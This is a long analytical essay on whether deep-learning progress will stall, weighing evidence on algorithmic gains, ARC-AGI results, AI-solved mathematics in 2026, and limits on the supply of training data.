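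The result still weakens premise (2) in one respect. The compute was the same for the old and the new text, so the twelvefold gain didn't come from using more of it. Most of the gain came from choosing and cleaning the text better, which is neither a new theory of learning nor simply "more data".

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Academic experiments stop far below the frontier, and companies rarely reveal how much compute they use. Kaplan disclosed some details of Anthropic's compute use in December 2026, in his article responding to OpenAI's loss curve. He wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家 reported that many used far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect,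 added that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders often overestimate the company's training compute.

The largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A Claude model just under the limit would have used about 2.6 times as much. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the extra compute would remove only 16% of the reducible loss, far too little to explain the difference between a chatbot of 2024 and the agents of 2026. Premise (2) doesn't fit these models unless reinforcement learning and data count as scale.

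However, the figure covers only the training of a model, not the research behind it. To find a better method, a company has to try many that fail, and each trial uses compute. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some of what appears to be algorithmic progress therefore comes from compute that the company used earlier on experiments.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the researchers as "confident" that faster growth in training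 compute was not the cause. They attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

Compute could still have been contributing. Suppose that growing compute had provided half of the old rate of progress and continued to provide the same amount. For the total rate to rise from 1 to 1.9, the contribution from everything else would have had to rise from 0.5 to 1.4, nearly threefold. METR's finding concerns the speed-up, and much of the steady progress may still have come from larger training runs.

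Readers also have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's further cautions that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade, and that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been greater than its records suggest, which would make the recent pace look faster than it was. Kaplan's statement comes from a company describing its own success, but the two accounts agree, and METR had access to the compute figures.

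### New concepts or good engineering

None of this settles whether the improvements were conceptual in sense C, which requires that a gain remain when data, parameters and compute are equal. The transformer easily meets that requirement, so premise (2), as stated, is false for 2012 to 2023 as a whole.

The argument that the gains came from scale rather than new ideas is stronger if it is limited to the years after 2017. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* summarises the improvements to the core learning method as the transformer itself plus perhaps another factor of 10 since 2018. Most of the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as a better optimiser or rescaling numbers at a different point in the network, are closer to tuning than to a new concept. Chinchilla's rule is harder to classify, because it changed how developers used their computing budgets but did so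 largely by correcting errors in earlier measurements.

Strictly, better data fails the test because the old and new methods no longer have the same data, but people did have to think of training a classifier to choose web pages. Reasoning models are the best candidate for a new concept since the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning helped as much as increasing pretraining compute about tenfold, though reasoning models need more computation whenever someone uses them. However, rewarding successful attempts is a decades-old principle, as is the alpha-beta pruning that Deep Blue relied on. Getting such rewards to work on a large pretrained language model was new.

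Premise (2) holds only in a weaker form: since 2017, no change to the basic network has mattered as much as the transformer, and most progress has come from larger budgets, better data, reinforcement learning and careful engineering. To predict a stall, the critics also have to show that engineering progress will stop, and at Anthropic it appears to have sped up.

Ilya Sutskever drew a different conclusion from the same history. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. He doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform the models, because their basic fault, in his view, was that they generalised dramatically worse than people do. He thought correcting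 this would take a new idea, but not necessarily the largest computers, since the inventors of the transformer had used no more than 64 chips at a time.

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that last point. The transformer did look better in small experiments, but they could not have shown most of its eventual advantage. Another method might look mediocre, or even worse than the existing one, until someone tried it with far more compute, so a small laboratory that came up with it could discard it.

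Sutskever's wider forecast has partly held up. In his account of 2026, Kaplan credits research more than scale. But Pachocki attributes the recent fall in OpenAI's loss to investment in computing power as well as to long-term research. Neither company has published anything that points to the kind of new principle of generalisation Sutskever had in mind.

AI systems might eventually supply the missing ideas themselves. Anthropic told METR that for now AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. Much research consists of running experiments that somebody has already thought of. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data are of this sort, and that an automated researcher could filter the text in different ways, train a model on each version and keep whichever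 works best. If progress depends mostly on many such trials, AI can speed it up a lot before it can invent anything comparable to the transformer.

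## Whether scaled models can solve problems unlike their training data

Sutskever's complaint that models generalise far worse than people is the critics' third premise in sense D. In its strongest form, the premise is that scaling broadens a model's training data without changing how the model generalises. On this view, a model trained on ten times as much text scores higher because fewer questions are unlike its training data, but it does no better than a smaller model on the questions that still are. Researchers can't test this with ordinary exams, because nobody knows how many of the questions resemble something in the training data. They have instead used puzzles designed for the purpose and, in 2026, unsolved mathematical problems.

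### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, gave this view its most careful form in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, leaving out some weights, his measure is

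generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the learner has to work out because its training doesn't contain it. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it received in training. Block's conversation machine scores zero, since its list leaves nothing to work out. Suppose two systems solve a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and priors and experience add up to 0.3 for one and 1.2 for the other. Dividing the difficulty by these totals gives the first a score of 2 and the second 0.5. More training data can therefore raise a system's skill while lowering its intelligence in Chollet's sense. He defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so the formula is mainly a guide to designing tests.

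Brenden Lake and colleagues had made a similar case from psychology in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2017). One example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind system played for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional who had practised for two hours. An improved version eventually reached 83% of the professional's score, but after five hours of play it had reached less than 2%. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would need retraining. Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to people's models of cause and effect, their intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and their ability to build new concepts out of familiar parts.

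Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the problem is what language models learn to predict. Transformer quotes him as saying, before he left Meta in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its input into an abstract description and predicts that description instead of every word or pixel. Given a video of a car on a tree-lined road, it should predict where the car will go and ignore the leaves. Meta trained one version, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct a robot arm to move objects it had never seen. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, aims to build models like this that predict the consequences of actions, so that a system can use them to plan.

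He has also argued that a model writing one token after another is bound to drift into error. If each token has a probability e of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens is sound with probability

(1 − e)^n

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a model produces 10,000 tokens without an error is about 1 in 22,000. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them. The second assumption fails for reasoning models, since reinforcement learning rewards them for catching their own mistakes.

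### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published a test along with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that every black area completely enclosed by green has turned yellow. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting, and inside and outside. Each has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should be of little use.

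For four years the results supported Chollet. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score rose only from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, while developers scaled up base language models by a factor of more than 10,000. GPT-4o, working alone, solved about 5%. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC AGI 2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* recounts that OpenAI's o3 scored nearly 76% in December 2024, and passed the human mark of 85% when given far more computing time. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, so better text prediction can't account for the jump. These results fit the critics' view of pretraining quite well, but they also show that a different kind of training could produce gains that scaling up base models had not.

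However, OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. By the first estimates, it cost about $17 to $20 a puzzle, while Chollet could pay a person about $5 to solve one.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 and was meant to be harder for machines but not for people. According to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, while language models without reasoning training scored 0%. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* gives early scores and costs for individual models. The best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say the year's defining method was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a program for each puzzle, tests it and keeps improving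 it.

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that three other teams passed 85%. Chen's system ran without internet access and used open-source AI, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

The third version is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% when Chollet (2026) introduced the test in March. Shortly afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts and found that the models often identified the effect of a single action correctly but drew wrong conclusions from it about how the game worked. By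 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

| Test | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | People | 85% | about $5 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, less computing time (2024) | 76% | $17 to $20 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude 3.7 (2025) | 0% | $0.12 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 1.3% | $0.004 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry (2025) | 24% | about $0.20 a puzzle |
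| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry (2026) | 91.25% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, own notes only (September 2026) | 62.7% | $26,098 for the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept (September 2026) | 99.9% | $18,817 for the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, own notes only (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning kept (December 2026) | 100% | – |

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from two ways of connecting the model to the games. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the second, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the choice of set-up mattered more than how long the model reasoned, since the model scored 96.7% in the second set-up even with reasoning turned off. The second set-up seems the fairer comparison with people,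 who remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, but the standard one is better for comparing models from different companies.

The result bears on Chollet's definition because the test measures how much experience a player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. GPT-6 Astra was still far more expensive than people. ARC Prize paid people about $13 a game plus $5 for each game completed, so the price of the best run would have paid people to complete over 1,000 games.

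The replays are also relevant to Marcus's claim that networks lack anything like algebraic variables. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game that recorded objects, coordinates and rules as symbols, and it used this shorthand to plan its moves. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, such as one that predicted the paths of moving guards. Marcus wanted engineers to combine networks with symbolic systems, but in these games the network wrote the symbolic part itself.

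These results don't rule out that the model had met similar problems in training. In late 2025 the ARC Prize team noticed that Google's Gemini 3, given the older puzzles as grids of numbers, correctly named the colour each number stands for without being told. It had evidently trained on a lot of ARC material. The hidden puzzles still had new rules, but they have less of what Chollet calls "generalisation difficulty" for a model that has practised thousands of similar ones. The third test also has public games, and a developer could build thousands more in the same style. The rise from below 1% to nearly 100% in six months is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to a different type of game.

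Success on such a test doesn't require much scale either. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It did far better than the enormous language models of early 2025, though it can presumably do nothing else. ARC Prize itself doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. For early 2027, ARC Prize plans a fourth test, with tasks that require creating new ideas.

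### Apple's puzzle study and the replies

Chollet's puzzles vary in kind, whereas "The Illusion of Thinking" (June 2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used increasingly long versions of the same four puzzles, whose difficulty could be set exactly. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. The researchers tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared some of them with similar models that did not reason at length.

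Reasoning helped little or not at all on the easiest puzzles, but it did help on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete the 31 moves for five disks almost perfectly but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. The Apple team suspected that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had seen few solutions. Of the team's findings, this contrast is the most relevant to sense D.

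Alex Lawsen, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known reply with the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. He pointed out that the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three people. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit in the permitted output, and that models sometimes stopped on purpose because the list was getting too long. When he asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

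The limit on output doesn't explain the whole collapse. With ten disks, the solution has 1,023 moves. At roughly ten tokens a move, that is about 10,000 tokens, well under the 64,000 the Apple team allowed. A better explanation is the strict scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, since one wrong move makes the whole solution count as wrong. The table assumes that every move has the same chance of being right.

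| Disks | Moves | No mistakes at 99% per move | No mistakes at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A model that is equally reliable at every puzzle size would thus seem to fail suddenly between five and ten disks. Having the algorithm didn't help the models, which also suggests that their difficulty was in carrying out a long procedure, not in finding one. The calculation doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles.

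Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in July 2025 and agreed with each side about one puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight disks when they had to produce only a few moves at a time, so the output limit did not explain the failures. But when given only river crossings that have a solution, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs.

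Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the company Cognizant then completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system, published in November 2025, used a small OpenAI model and asked it for only one move at a time. It collected several answers for each move and accepted one only when it led its nearest rival by a set number of votes. If the model is right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and the required lead is four, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about

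(0.01 / 0.99)^4 ≈ 1 in 100 million

so all the moves come out right about 99% of the time. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result shows nothing about discovering methods. But it answers LeCun's formula: errors multiply only if nothing catches them.

### The mathematics of 2026

Unsolved mathematics problems are in one respect a better test than puzzles, because no solution exists for a model to have read. At the beginning of 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models had not yet solved problems that needed creativity. By September, he wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) that they were "autonomously resolving major open questions".

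The first major result came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. A week later, mathematicians adapted the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

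In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench* dates to 1939. The conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a rule scales volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another rule of the same type can undo it. The counterexample is a rule for lists of three numbers that gives the same output for two different inputs, so nothing can undo it. Terence Tao noted that anyone can check the counterexample very quickly but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

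On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One paper concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, all the zeros that matter lie on the centre line, at 1/2, of a strip running from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges, and the model excluded them everywhere beyond 7/8. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension.

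Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* that the maintainers of Lean and its main library declared full confidence in the proof the next day. Within days, Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

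These cases are the most famous, but there are others. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. It also tested whether AI mainly finds counterexamples, which a fast machine might reach by trying many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share at 21% in the October papers.

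### Recombination or new ideas

A critic can reply that the new solutions were built from known parts. Leech and colleagues note that the October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports that many of the papers combined ideas from distant branches of mathematics, using more knowledge than one person could have. On this view the models interpolate, as Marcus said in 2018, within a very large set of known techniques.

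This reply is compatible with creative work, because if carrying a method into a field where nobody had used it counts as interpolation, most human mathematics does too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing a smooth shape with a different kind of object borrowed from another field. He found it in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that he thought could hardly be further apart, and he still called the solutions deeply creative. Krakauer and colleagues required this kind of reuse before they would call a system intelligent. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), a computer scientist's account of the release, credits all 372 papers with clever new ideas.

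Another objection is that some of the credit belongs to people. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow in September, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The dispute shows how hard it is to be sure what a model has read. But it concerns one result, and unpublished hints can't plausibly explain the hundreds of solutions across most of mathematics in the October papers. The agents behind those papers worked on their own, using on average about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models.

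OpenAI has not released data on its agents' failures, which is a more serious gap in the evidence. It gave the agents about 4,000 problems, and they solved or partly solved about 9%, but there is no data on the rest, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. If the failures had something in common, such as needing a wholly new theory, they would show where the models stop generalising. A 9% success rate on problems that had defeated specialists is still far higher than the near-zero rate that premise (3) in sense D predicts.

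These results refute the premise as a general claim about deep learning, but they don't show that adding data and compute was enough. The models had a pretraining loss of about 0.76, but they also went through extensive reinforcement learning, and nobody outside the companies knows how well a base model of the same size would have done without it.

### Where feedback is slow or scarce

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a program can check a formal proof in minutes or hours and failed attempts use only computing time. Success in mathematics doesn't show that models generalise equally well in the slow, unrepeatable work that Patel had in mind, such as elections and court cases.

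In mathematics, AI models are superhuman at finding proofs that a program can check, but mediocre at explaining them. Models can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct, but no program can check whether a person will learn anything from it. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) that the AI proofs she has examined are inelegant and bury their ideas. She adds that developers train models to find answers, not to help people understand them. Geordie Williamson, another mathematician, says that specialists quickly learned from the Jacobian counterexample that they had been approaching the problem wrongly, but that a large advance on Hadamard matrices a month later came with no indication of how the AI had achieved it.

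Models also lag at writing prose. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly digest of AI news, judged in November 2026 that they remain remarkably bad at it. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gives models most of an obscure detective novel from the genre's golden age and asks them to predict the next scene. They write better this way than when she asks for a piece of writing, but she still finds it very hard to get good prose out of them. A lack of examples can't be the reason, because models were trained on far more fiction than formal proofs, but nobody has a quick and reliable way to grade a novel.

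In the sciences, the main limit on progress is the need for experiments. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* notes that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure at a problem physicists have failed to solve for generations is weak evidence about the models. The article makes a stronger general point that physicists need experimental results to choose between mathematically possible theories, and reasoning alone can't provide them.

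Some skills spread beyond the tasks a developer trained for. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and better than most systems built for robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports gains on tasks the model was never explicitly trained to do. However, a simulator gives immediate feedback and lets the model repeat a failed attempt any number of times.

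## Whether the supply of data will run out, and what can replace it

A simulator can produce practice data for as long as someone pays to run it, but pretraining has depended on text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is limited. The critics' fourth premise, that deep learning's inputs can't keep growing, is therefore true of human text. Their argument depends on how soon developers reach the limit, and how much further they can then improve models by using more computing power on the same text.

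### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate, which they revised in 2024. They began with the web pages in Google's search index:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of text per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The number of pages is the least certain figure and could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Allowing for the uncertainty in every factor raised the middle estimate to 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

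Villalobos and colleagues estimated from other researchers' filtering experiments that only 10% to 40% of this text, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens, was good enough for training. They multiplied this by three to five because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised work, gives a total of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That total includes the repeats, so the amount of distinct text is much smaller.

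The forecast combined two projections of demand. One extended the growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other started from the expected growth in compute. With Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter and the rule C = 6ND, a model needs

D = √(20C/6)

tokens. The need for text therefore grows only as the square root of compute. A model would use up the whole stock at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 500 times the 10^26 FLOP that the biggest runs probably passed in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to get there in about 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on more text would get there sooner, by 2027 with five times as many tokens per parameter and by 2025 with a hundred times as many.

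The first version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality because it assumed that about half of a good training set had to be books, scientific papers and other curated text. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models could be trained on the same text more than once, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. The estimate grew because training methods changed, and it could grow again for the same reason.

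As of 2026, no developer has reported using a training set anywhere near 300 trillion tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for its model *Kimi K2* (2025), about as many as Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier. DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for the V4 models it released in April 2026. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's size, they would have reached about 90 trillion tokens after two years. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their figures, and Patel guesses that frontier models may use as many as 200 trillion. Even DeepSeek describes its pretraining data only as public and licensed, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is repeated or machine-written.

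DeepSeek's larger V4 model also shows that developers partly choose how much text they need. It uses 49 billion parameters on each token, so by the 6ND rule its pretraining took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a quarter of the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model, on twice as much text. Developers train smaller networks on more text so that the models need less compute to run, but if text became scarce, they could train larger networks on the same text instead. Epoch AI calculates that this could improve models as much as ordinary scaling with up to 100 times the compute, after which the gains would level off.

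Some kinds of text are already scarce. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and that the Chinese government plans to build national data sets by 2028. If Chinese makes up the same share of Google's index, the index contains under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese text before filtering. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics and medicine as scarce too. Owners are also closing off text that used to be free to collect. According to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026), about 79% of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers, and Reddit earns about $60 million a year by licensing its discussions.

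### Reading the same text again

The cheapest response is to repeat the text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what this is worth by training over 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes through the same text. They assumed that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the one before. If every pass is worth 6.1% less than the last, even endless passes add up to only 1/0.061, or about 16.4 times the value of the first. They wrote this as

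D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. R* is a constant that describes how slowly repeats lose their value, and the experiments put it at about 15.4. Four passes means three repeats, so the text is worth

1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 3.7

fresh sets of the same size.

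| Passes through the text | Worth in fresh data sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

When training text is repeated, the first few repeats are almost as good as new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that they could replace up to half of the English text with Python code without hurting the model's results on language tasks. Doubling the supply with code and then training on all of it four times gives eight times as many tokens, which the researchers expected to be about as good as new ones.

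The ceiling of 16 is much less certain. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded runs from the fit if extra passes or parameters had made the loss worse, because in their formula gains can level off but not reverse. The constant of 15.4 also depends on their assumption that surplus parameters, like repeated text, lose value. When they let only the text lose value, the formula fitted slightly less well and the constant fell to 2.9, which would put the ceiling below four data sets.

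Later studies have put the limit both lower and higher. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted the same kind of formula to other models trained on the same web collection and got a constant of 4.4. Yan et al. (2026), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, found that the number of useful passes depends on the size and type of the data set, so small experiments may make repetition look worse than it would be for a frontier model. Developers can also reuse a small specialised collection more times if they mix it with plenty of general text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, from Apple, found that scarce text in such a mixture could be reused 15 to 20 times.

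### Getting more from each pass

Repeating the training text stops helping because the network overfits, meaning it memorises accidental details of that text that don't help it predict other text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to prevent overfitting when text is limited but compute is not. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

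With the usual settings, the loss rose with too many passes over the data or too many parameters. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, which makes memorising harder by keeping parameter values small. The largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, every increase in size lowered the loss, which approached a limit of 3.43.

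Kim and colleagues got below that limit with ensembles, training several networks separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. This may help because each network picks up different clues. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the projected limit for a single network of any size. The researchers estimated that by using more and larger networks, a developer could match the usual recipe with 5.17 times less text. That recipe already included repeated passes over the text, so this saving is in addition to any gain from repetition.

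Running an ensemble takes a lot of computing power, but the team trained one small network to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. They also used the method to train an existing model further in mathematics. An ensemble trained several times over on 4 billion tokens beat the standard method with all 73 billion. This result is more practical than the fivefold saving, which compares the usual recipe with the projected limit for infinitely many networks of infinite size.

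Two studies from 2026 found smaller savings. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained the model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, while it still had to predict each next token. This makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised phrases. Added to strong weight decay, the method had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much text. Wu and colleagues used sparse training, in which many of a network's connections are switched off at any moment and the set of active connections keeps changing. With half of the connections off, the constant for repeated text rose from 4.4 to 6.9, so the ceiling rose from 5.4 data sets to 7.9.

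Diffusion language models have attracted more attention. They learn to fill in tokens hidden at random places, whereas ordinary language models predict the next token, so a diffusion model has different tokens to predict on each pass through the same text. Work such as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models gain more from repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced that result with 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay: the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary one 3.42. The method for scoring diffusion models somewhat overstates their loss, so the two are about equal, and most of the reported advantage came from poor settings for the ordinary model.

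Diffusion models also need more compute, though less than researchers had thought. A widely cited 2025 study estimated that they need 16 times as much as an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They found a multiple of 17.8 when they scored the models with the old method, which fills in tokens in random order. In use, a diffusion model first fills in the tokens it predicts with the highest confidence. Scoring the same models in that order reduced the multiple to 12.8.

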